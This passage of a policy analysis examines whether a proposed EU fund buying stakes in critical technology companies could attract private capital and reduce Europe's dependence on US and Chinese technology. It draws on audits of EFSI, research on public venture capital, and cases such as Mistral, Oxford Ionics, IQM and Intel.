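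The figures for private money are even less reliable. The EIB Group put EFSI's private finance at €362.6 billion at the end of 2022 and €331.8 billion a year later, a drop of about €31 billion after the investment period had ended. The total for all investment fell by only €8 billion over the same year. The private finance figure is therefore not a firm basis for planning another fund.

None of this shows how much investment EFSI caused. The European Court of Auditors gives the example of a €15,000 project. EFSI added the full €15,000 if nobody would have financed the project otherwise, but only €5,000 if it would have gone ahead at €10,000. The official method counted €15,000 in both cases. Two evaluations in 2018 recommended checking whether EFSI had crowded out private investors, but the Commission had not done so by the end of 2024. It said that it lacked timely data and that a proper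 comparison would have had to continue well after the programme ended.

Fund managers were more positive. The auditors questioned 12 intermediaries that had received EFSI equity money, and 11 thought the EIB Group's involvement had attracted other investors. That is plausible, because a large public investor examines a fund carefully before joining and others may trust its judgement. But managers whose funds had received public money could be expected to say this, and the auditors did not choose the sample to be representative.

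An earlier audit, published by the European Court of Auditors in 2019, came closer to measuring what EFSI added. It found that nearly a third of the projects in EFSI's infrastructure and innovation programme could have found finance without it, though on less favourable terms, and that EFSI had partly replaced other financial schemes that the EU budget was already supporting. Science|Business' *Auditors say Commission and EIB exaggerated benefits of the Juncker Plan* (2019) reports that the EIB's president disputed the auditors' methods and the Commission said the auditors lacked "the full picture". Their objections were partly right, because better terms can make a project larger or quicker, and a company that could have borrowed elsewhere still gains something from them. But the headline figure overstated this gain by implying that it equalled the whole value of the project.

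The auditors also studied more than 1,000 EU-backed loan, guarantee and equity schemes that predated EFSI, from 2007 to 2013. They found them expensive and poor at attracting private investment, according to Science|Business' *EU-backed financial schemes largely unsuccessful, says accounting watchdog* (2016). Many of these schemes were less like STEF than EFSI is, because regional authorities ran them.

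InvestEU, which replaced EFSI for 2021 to 2027, also uses a guarantee to attract other money. The European Court of Auditors asked the Commission to stop crediting InvestEU with the results of other EU programmes, and to decide by 2026 how to adjust for cancelled financing. For future guarantee programmes, it wants the Commission to count only money that has reached companies, and to assess afterwards how much of the investment was additional. These recommendations might not cover STEF, because a fund that buys shares with cash does not need a guarantee. They would be more likely to apply if the EU adopted CEPS's March proposal for a quantum fund inside InvestEU.

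### Targets missed and met

Sceptics can also point to the EU's record on large technology targets. Gupta makes the most detailed case, drawing mostly on the auditors' reports, though parts of it are stronger than others.

In 2018 the Commission set a goal of €20 billion of public and private investment in AI over 2018 to 2020, and €20 billion a year after that. AI Watch, the Commission's monitoring service, estimated that the EU invested €7.9 billion to €9 billion in 2019. Gupta compares this with the annual target and concludes that the EU reached 40 to 45% of it. But that target applied only after 2020. Reaching €20 billion over three years required an average of about €6.7 billion a year, which the 2019 estimate exceeded. The auditors' 2024 report on AI, which Gupta quotes, is more damaging. It found that the EU had "so far had little success" in building an AI ecosystem, and that its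 investment gap with the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, even though the EU may have been on course for its own target.

The Chips Act has fallen further short of its target, which was to double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. In April 2025 the auditors called this "very unlikely", since the Commission's own forecast for 2030 was 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022. Gupta blames the Act's dependence on money from others, because the EU itself managed only about €4.5 billion of the roughly €86 billion the Act was supposed to mobilise.

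Market share hardly moved under the Chips Act, but the Act did attract investment, which is fairly encouraging for STEF's fundraising. Even the €52 billion already under way is more than eleven times the EU's own €4.5 billion. STEF is unlikely to match that ratio, because much of that money was national subsidy, and chipmakers invested because governments offered to pay part of the cost of a factory. STEF would be asking investors to share the risk on a company with no subsidy attached.

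The EU's supercomputers are the usual example of a target it met. The EU shared their cost with the countries that host them. It paid half the cost of JUPITER, a computer at Jülich that was the first in Europe to perform a billion billion calculations a second, and Germany paid the other half, so no money was needed from pension funds. The programme is good evidence that governments will match EU money when they get something specific for it. But they matched it one to one, which on STEF's €7.1 billion would give a fund of €14.3 billion.

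Batteries are a less clear success. Gupta reports that European production capacity has grown about two hundredfold, but mostly through Asian manufacturers. Private investors from outside Europe put in large amounts once there was a market. STEF might also find it easier to raise €42.9 billion if it accepted American or Gulf investors, but officials have not said whether it would.

### Crowding in and crowding out

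Economists have studied government venture capital for more than twenty years, and their findings are more favorable to public investors than the audits are. In one of the broadest studies, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015) compared companies in 25 countries that received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. Companies with both public and private backers raised more money than those with only private backers, and much more than those with only public ones. Markets with more public venture money also had more venture-backed companies and more funding per company. If public funds mostly displaced private ones, adding public money should have left both figures about the same.

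This does not prove that public money attracted the private investment. Governments may set up funds where venture capital is already growing, and public managers may invest in the companies that private investors like best. Brander and colleagues could adjust for some of these differences, but not all of them.

Canada is the standard warning that subsidised venture funds can crowd out other investors. From the 1980s, its governments gave generous tax credits to people who put their savings into venture funds sponsored by trade unions. The credit let savers accept a poor return, so these funds could outbid unsubsidised rivals for companies. Cumming and MacIntosh (2006) concluded that the funds displaced so much other investment that Canada may have ended up with less venture capital in total.

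Who leads the investment also seems to matter. Grilli and Murtinu (2014) followed young European technology companies and found that government funds investing alone did little for growth in sales or jobs. Companies grew faster when public and private funds invested together under a private fund's lead, probably because private managers bring contacts and experience and have more to lose from a bad choice.

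These findings support having STEF invest alongside private funds at the price those funds negotiate, which the Commission said in June it wanted. They are much weaker evidence on whether investments above €300 million would push up prices, because most of the companies in the studies raised a few million euros.

The research also exposes a weakness in targeting any leverage ratio, because STEF could reach a high ratio while changing very little. A manager who has to show six private euros for each public one will look for companies that private investors already want, and those companies need public money least. A quantum start-up that nobody else will fund has a ratio of zero, even though every euro it received from STEF would be additional.

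### Equal terms and state aid

EU law also gives STEF a reason to invest on equal terms with private investors. The treaties restrict state aid, meaning advantages that governments give to particular companies from public funds. Money that EU institutions control is generally outside these rules, but national contributions can fall under them, and STEF is likely to mix the two. Investing on equal terms avoids the problem as long as private investors provide a significant share of the money, and the Commission's guidelines on risk finance accept 30% as significant.

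At six to one, private investors would supply about 86% of the fund, so it would pass that test comfortably. The difficulty is attracting those investors. On equal terms, STEF has no extra incentive to offer them, and a pension fund will compare it with any other growth fund. STEF's investments would be larger, riskier and longer than those of existing schemes, and cautious pension funds tend to avoid all three. However, it could give them access to companies that few European funds can afford, perhaps with lower fees.

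Better terms for other investors would attract more money, at a cost to the EU. Suppose that STEF reaches €50 billion and then loses a fifth of it, or €10 billion. On equal terms, the EU loses €1.4 billion and the other investors lose €8.6 billion. If the EU has agreed to take the first losses, as DIGITALEUROPE wants public bodies to do on some investments, it loses its entire €7.1 billion and the others lose €2.9 billion, or less than 7% of what they put in. A high leverage ratio limits this protection. With one euro in seven coming from the EU, its money can cover losses of only up to 14% of the fund. If the EU put in one euro for every two from other investors, it could cover losses of up to a third, but the fund would be much smaller.

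EFSI used both approaches. In its standard equity portfolio, the EU and the EIB shared the risk equally. For some investments with national development banks, the EU covered 95% of the first losses. Under ESCALAR, a smaller scheme aimed at funds for scale-ups, public money went into shares with less risk and a lower return, according to the European Court of Auditors. Private investors carried more of the risk and stood to keep more of the gain if the companies did well. That may suit venture investors, who care most about the few very large successes, but it would suit pension funds less.

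Unequal terms may count as aid to the investors who benefit from them. The standing exemptions for risk capital cover smaller companies and much smaller sums than those planned for STEF, so the Commission would probably have to examine and approve any special terms funded with national money. Approval is possible but takes time, and competitors can challenge the decision in court.

Investors who supply six-sevenths of a fund will expect most of the say in how it is run. With a seventh of the votes, the EU could not stop STEF from selling a company to the highest bidder unless the other investors had agreed in advance to give it a veto. They would want something in return, such as a lower price or protection against losses. Each condition that makes the fund more useful to governments therefore makes it harder to raise six euros from other investors for every euro from the EU.

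### After the fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, just as the Commission was preparing to ask for private money. The fall matters to STEF mainly because it affects the big institutions whose money the fund would need.

Many pension funds limit the share of their portfolio they hold in unlisted companies. A pension fund with €100 billion might hold €50 billion in listed shares and €5 billion, its limit of 5%, in unlisted companies. If listed shares fall by 20%, the portfolio shrinks to €90 billion. The unlisted holdings have no daily market price, so their recorded value stays at €5 billion, which is now 5.6% of the total. The pension fund is over its limit without having bought anything, and may refuse new commitments until share prices recover or it can sell some unlisted holdings. AI shares alone would have to fall a long way to push a diversified investor over its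 limit, but they make up a large part of the American market that European pension funds invest in.

Lower share prices also reduce the valuation an AI company can expect when it lists, and so the price investors will pay for its shares before then. Mistral was valued at over €21 billion in September, before most of the fall. A company in that position may wait rather than sell shares for less than in its last round, which would leave STEF with fewer deals to lead.

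In a slump, STEF's money would buy more, and if American funds withdrew from Europe, it would be less likely to displace private investors. But private investors are also least willing to invest alongside public money in such a market, so the leverage ratio would fall when the fund was most useful. To reach €50 billion in a slump, the EU and the governments would have to put in much more than €7.1 billion.

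The fall may be over before EU money arrives, which is unlikely to happen before 2028, and investors will decide based on prices and interest rates at that time. The intentions declared in November will be tested sooner. The Brussels Times reports that the EIB Group expects the new Tech Champions fund to make its first investment decisions within weeks. Any later closing will show how many of the fourteen investors were willing to sign after the fall.

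## Whether public stakes would reduce dependence on US and Chinese technology

STEF would buy shares in European companies, while Europe depends mostly on chips, cloud services and AI models bought from abroad. A public stake makes Europe more independent only if the company would otherwise have come under foreign control, or if European buyers use its products in place of foreign ones.

### Owners, suppliers and customers

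A European technology company can depend on foreigners in three ways. It may have foreign owners, who decide where the next laboratory goes and whether to sell the company. It may need foreign suppliers, as most of the European economy does for advanced chips and cloud computing. And it may rely on foreign customers for revenue or a foreign stock exchange to raise money.

A company can escape one of these forms of dependence and still have the others. Asian-owned factories located in Europe make most of its batteries. European public bodies paid for the whole JUPITER supercomputer at Jülich, but it runs on about 24,000 chips from the American company Nvidia.

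A public stake affects ownership directly, but its effect on which suppliers Europeans use is slow and uncertain, because the fund has to back a company with a competitive product and buyers then have to switch to it. A stake brings in no customers, though a large investor could save a company from having to list in New York to raise its next few hundred million.

### What a shareholder can do

How much a stake protects a company depends on the rights that come with it:

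| Right | What the holder can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Vote in proportion to its shares; in many countries, a quarter to a third of the votes can block a merger | Growth investors usually own less than that |
| Board seat | See inside information and vote on strategy | Directors must act in the company's interest, even against the wishes of the investor who appointed them |
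| Veto by contract | Stop a sale, a move of headquarters or a transfer of patents | Usually ends when the company lists on a stock exchange |
| Golden share | Use special vetoes, however few shares it owns | EU law restricts golden shares held by governments |
| Right of first refusal | Buy shares at the price an outsider has offered | The holder needs the cash |

The Commission has not settled which of these rights STEF would hold, and its announcement does not mention shareholder rights. Two sets of rights would also have to be negotiated, since the EU would be one of the fund's owners and the fund would be one of each company's owners.

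When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government received a golden share that lets the president stop the company from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or transferring production abroad. European governments have less freedom to hold such shares. Since 2002 the EU's Court of Justice has struck down several national golden shares because they discouraged investors from other member states. It has accepted narrow ones that protect public security, such as Belgium's powers over its gas network. A veto that STEF negotiated as an ordinary investor would probably be easier to defend than one written into law.

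Vetoing a sale to a higher foreign bidder costs shareholders money. Suppose STEF owns 20% of a company, an American group offers €3 billion for it, and the best European offer is €2 billion. If STEF blocks the American sale, it gives up €200 million and the other shareholders give up €800 million. If the fund raises six euros from other investors for every euro of EU money, as officials hope, those investors would bear about €171 million of STEF's loss. An independent manager with a duty to them would want to accept the American offer. A veto therefore protects Europe only if the fund's rules specify when the manager must put European ownership ahead of profit.

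A right of first refusal does not force anyone to accept a low price, but using it is expensive. If STEF owned 10% of a company and an American group offered €5 billion for the whole company, matching the offer would cost STEF €4.5 billion. That is 9% of a €50 billion fund, and well over half of a fund that raised only the EU's €7 billion.

### Mistral AI

Mistral already has a public shareholder in Bpifrance, France's state investment bank. Bpifrance joined the company's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, along with Nvidia and several American venture firms, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). ASML invested €1.3 billion and became the main shareholder with 11%, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, a gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025).

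That money bought ASML limited influence. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, according to Invezz's *Mistral AI secures €1.7 billion as ASML becomes top backer* (2025), but the committee is advisory. Mistral's founders together kept majority control, according to a company statement quoted in an AFP report in Columbia Gorge News. Mistral has since raised more money, some of it from the Scaleup Europe Fund, at a valuation of over €21 billion. At that valuation, €1 billion from STEF would buy less than 5% of the company.

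As long as Mistral's founders keep control, nobody can buy the company without their consent, so a public stake would guard only against a sale they chose to make. It would become more useful if later funding rounds diluted their control or they wanted to sell. An investor can best negotiate a veto over a sale when the company needs money, which is an argument for investing before a buyer appears.

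In June 2025 Mistral announced a computing service that would start with 18,000 Nvidia chips at a site south of Paris, hosted by the French data-centre company Eclairion. The Brussels Times' *EU clears transatlantic takeover of key data centre firm without concerns* (2026) reported that the Commission cleared three investors to take joint control of Eclairion in November 2026. One is American, and another is Caisse des Dépôts, the French public institution that part-owns Bpifrance. The French state thus has an interest in both Mistral and its data-centre host, but the chips still come from Nvidia, which has them made in Taiwan.

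The US government decides whether Nvidia may export its advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of such chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. The caps applied by country, so public ownership would not have exempted a company from them.

In the short run, a stake in Mistral might increase what Europe spends on American technology, because when an AI developer raises €1 billion for computing, much of it will go to Nvidia. But dependence on chips is less dangerous than dependence on a model that runs on someone else's servers. If the United States stopped exporting chips, those already in France would keep working for years, whereas access to a remote model can end in a day, as Europeans found in June when they lost Claude Fable. A ministry that switched from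 an American model to Mistral's would still rely on American hardware, but it would have time to find a replacement.

It would get that benefit only if it ran the model on European computers. Microsoft and Amazon also offer Mistral's models on their clouds, and a customer who rents one there can lose access no matter how many shares the EU owns. The EU would need a contract with Mistral to secure computing time for hospitals or ministries in a crisis, and it could sign one without buying shares.

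A public investor can also supply computing power directly. The £500 million UK Sovereign AI Fund offers start-ups up to a million hours of processor time along with its investment. That equals about 114 chips running for a year, which could be very valuable to a ten-person start-up but would hardly matter to Mistral.

### Oxford Ionics and IQM

Ownership is a larger part of the problem in quantum computing, where Europe still has companies that foreign rivals want to buy. In June 2025 IonQ, a listed quantum computing company from Maryland, agreed to pay $1.075 billion for Oxford Ionics, a University of Oxford spin-out that builds quantum computers. eeNews Europe's *Europe prepares its Quantum Act* (2025) described the deal as a loss "with strategic implications" and an example of Europe, including the UK, losing start-ups to American companies.

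The sale of Oxford Ionics supports the Commission's fear more than it supports STEF as the remedy. STEF might not have been able to invest in the company, because Britain is outside the EU. Oxford Ionics had also raised only tens of millions of pounds, far less than a single STEF investment, so it was sold before reaching the stage the fund is meant for. An investor the size of the Scaleup Europe Fund would have been a more natural alternative.

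IonQ offered mainly its own shares, which made up about $1.065 billion of the price and traded at a very high valuation on the American stock market at the time. No European quantum company had listed shares worth enough to make a similar bid. STEF could have paid for Oxford Ionics to grow on its own, but the company's owners would then have had to turn down a billion dollars in shares they could eventually sell.

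Britain's loss is harder to assess. The founders were to stay, and IonQ said it would expand in Oxford, so the jobs and much of the knowledge remained. But an American company, subject to American export law, now decides where to manufacture and whom to supply first. This may not harm Britain for years, but it could do serious harm in a dispute.

IQM, the Finnish maker of quantum computers, shows that a small public stake may have little effect on where a company lists. In September 2025 it raised $320 million in a round led by an American firm, Ten Eleven Ventures. The Finnish state's investment company, Tesi, and the European Innovation Council also took part. A few months later IQM announced that it would list in America by merging with a special purpose acquisition company, according to *Europe urged to boost quantum investment amid funding gap*. Such a company is a shell that has already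 listed and raised cash, so merging with it is a quick way to go public. The deal valued IQM at about $1.8 billion.

A €300 million investment at that valuation would have given STEF roughly a sixth of IQM and might have let the company delay listing. STEF could also have bought shares from early investors who wanted their money back. But a delay would only have postponed the question of control, because any vetoes that public investors had negotiated would probably lapse once IQM listed, and a foreign rival could then bid for its shares on the open market.

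Finland instead used a group of domestic investors to strengthen Finnish ownership of the satellite company ICEYE. The state holding company Solidium led the group in ICEYE's June 2026 round, and two ministers welcomed the result, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Ministerit Strand ja Puisto tyytyväisiä suomalaisomistuksen vahvistumiseen ICEYE:ssa* (2026). The other members were Tesi, two pension insurers, Nokia and a Finnish venture firm. Several domestic shareholders who vote together can have some of the influence of one large shareholder, and a country can arrange this without an EU fund. This works best in countries where rich pension insurers and a company like Nokia are available to invest.

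### Blocking sales and buying European

A government does not need to own shares to prevent a foreign takeover. According to the law firm Freshfields, Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands have extended their screening laws to quantum technology, so foreign buyers need approval. Euronews' *France tightens checks on foreign purchases of 'sensitive' firms* (2026) reported that France tightened its rules again in August 2026. Screening costs the taxpayer very little and covers every company in a sector, while a fund protects only the companies it invests in.

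Screening has gaps, however. When the Commission called for evidence on the Quantum Act in 2025, it wanted to test whether inconsistent national screening rules were among the problems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's Code* (2025). A new EU regulation, which Freshfields expected in spring 2026, would require every member state to screen purchases in certain sectors. But governments would still decide for themselves whether to object, and they might not, just as Britain let IonQ's purchase go ahead when it had the power to stop it.

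A government that blocks a foreign takeover has to hope for another buyer. In 2020 France blocked the American group Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes night-vision components for the military. A French investment firm, HLD, bought it the following year for less than Teledyne had offered. If such cases lead investors to expect governments to rule out the highest bidders, they will pay less for shares in young companies, which makes the shortage of growth capital worse. STEF would be a useful complement to screening because it could be the European buyer, or at least supply the capital that screening deters.

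Foreign investment screening can also hinder the fund. Freshfields notes that the United States may review even small foreign investments in American businesses that work on controlled quantum technologies. Many ambitious European companies open an American subsidiary. If STEF wanted a board seat or a veto in such a company, it could need US government approval.

Public purchasing does more to change a company's suppliers and customers, which an equity stake hardly affects. A ministry that buys a European quantum computer gives the maker revenue and avoids a possible foreign supplier. The Commission could also use the Quantum Act's purchasing rules to require that certain critical parts come only from EU-controlled suppliers, Stanciuc reports. The Cloud and AI Development Act, part of the June package, would add to demand. It would require each government to plan investment in powerful computing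 infrastructure, including quantum computers, according to Inside Global Tech's *How the European Commission Aims to Promote the EU Quantum Sector* (2026).

The purchasing rules might also help keep companies European-owned. If only EU-controlled companies could sell quantum technology to public bodies, a European company would lose those customers if an American group bought it. The American group would therefore offer less, giving the founders a reason to stay independent without the EU investing any capital. The effect depends on how much public bodies buy, and it is weaker for companies whose customers are mostly private or foreign. In the meantime, taxpayers may pay more for worse machines.

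Daiva Rakauskaitė, a fund manager at Aneli Capital quoted in *Europe urged to boost quantum investment amid funding gap*, argued that any regulation now would only slow the quantum sector and that start-ups first need the freedom to move fast. Her warning is fair for detailed supply rules but less persuasive for public purchasing in general, because public laboratories and computing centres are many companies' first customers in such a young market.

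### The American stake in Intel

The United States, which has far more private capital than Europe, has also begun to buy shares. In August 2025 its government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share. It funded the purchase with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, so it got shares for money it had planned to give away.

The US government took no board seat at Intel and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Its main safeguard is a right to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel owns less than 51% of its chip-manufacturing business. This makes selling the factories more expensive for Intel's other shareholders without forbidding it. STEF could negotiate a similar right, which co-investors might accept more readily than a veto.

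The investment did well at first. Nvidia agreed the next month to invest $5 billion in Intel, and by the end of 2025 the share price was above $35, which gave the government a paper profit of over $6 billion. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the government's stake, since Intel was also cutting costs and chip shares were rising generally. Washington can also help a company without owning shares in it, through tariffs, export licences and pressure on customers. The Commission has fewer such powers, and an independent fund manager would have none.

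The US government's stake in Intel did not end the company's dependence on customers. A month before the deal, Intel had warned that it might abandon its next generation of manufacturing technology unless a major outside customer committed to it. After the deal, it told investors that having the government as a large shareholder might hurt its sales abroad, which were about three quarters of its revenue. European companies with public shareholders could also face suspicion in America or Asia, and they have a smaller home market to fall back on.

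The US government may now do the same in quantum computing. An anonymous post on tech-for-dev, which is weak evidence, describes a plan to buy $2 billion of shares in quantum companies. If that is right, American rivals of companies like IQM will have a public shareholder as well as access to more private capital.

### The comparison of scale

The €50 billion target looks very different depending on the comparison:

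| Investor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| STEF | €50 billion hoped for, over several years | Shares in critical technology companies |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | Roughly $650 billion planned for 2026, as of early that year | Mostly data centres and chips for AI |
| China's third national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan, about €42 billion | Chip industry |
| China's national AI industry fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan, about €7 billion | AI companies |
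| China's national venture guidance fund (2025) | 1 trillion yuan hoped for, about €120 billion, over 20 years | Young technology companies |

The four American companies plan to spend around €550 billion in a single year, or STEF's entire target about every 33 days. Over seven years, STEF would invest about €7 billion a year, 1.3% of that amount. The comparison is slightly unfair because the American companies are building data centres, while STEF would buy shares in companies that can also borrow, but no plausible amount of borrowing would close the gap. Mistral's American rival Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, the week before Mistral's €1.7 billion round, according to The Daily Upside's *The Dutch Connection*.

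STEF would be comparable with China's state funds, whose record should lower expectations for it. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and has owned shares in SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, for about a decade. SMIC has made real progress, but state ownership cannot get it ASML's most advanced machines, because the Dutch government does not license their export to China.

If the aim is to change who leads an industry, STEF's €50 billion would have much more effect in quantum technology than in AI. Stanciuc reports that American quantum start-ups raised about €7 billion in 2025 and EU ones €1.1 billion. If STEF put a tenth of its money into quantum over seven years, it would add about €700 million a year, nearly two thirds of what EU start-ups raised in 2025. The same amount would be negligible in the accounts of an American cloud company.

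Supporters of the fund can reply that Europe does not need to match the US or China. The Commission defines technological sovereignty in terms of control and a choice of suppliers. Its quantum strategy, eeNews Europe noted, aimed to make Europe "a" leader rather than "the" leader. On this view, Europe needs enough capacity of its own to keep hospitals, power grids and armed forces running if a foreign supplier cuts it off, and it needs a few products that other countries cannot do without.

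The argument for having an emergency supplier is much better than the one about catching up, and it also changes which companies the fund should invest in. An emergency supplier has to be available and good enough, but it may not be a profitable investment. An AI supplier also has to keep up, because a model that is adequate today may be of little use in two years. Europe would therefore have to keep paying for new models and the chips to train them.

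ASML's machines are the best example of a product that others cannot do without, since no other company makes the ones needed for the most advanced chips. Government shareholders had little to do with this. In 2012 ASML's foreign customers Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23% of the company between them to help it develop those machines, and accepted strict limits on their voting rights. Foreign investors without control therefore helped build Europe's strongest position in technology. The machines contain American parts, which is one reason the US government could press the Dutch government to restrict their sale to China. European ownership of ASML did not prevent this, though having more European suppliers of those parts might have.
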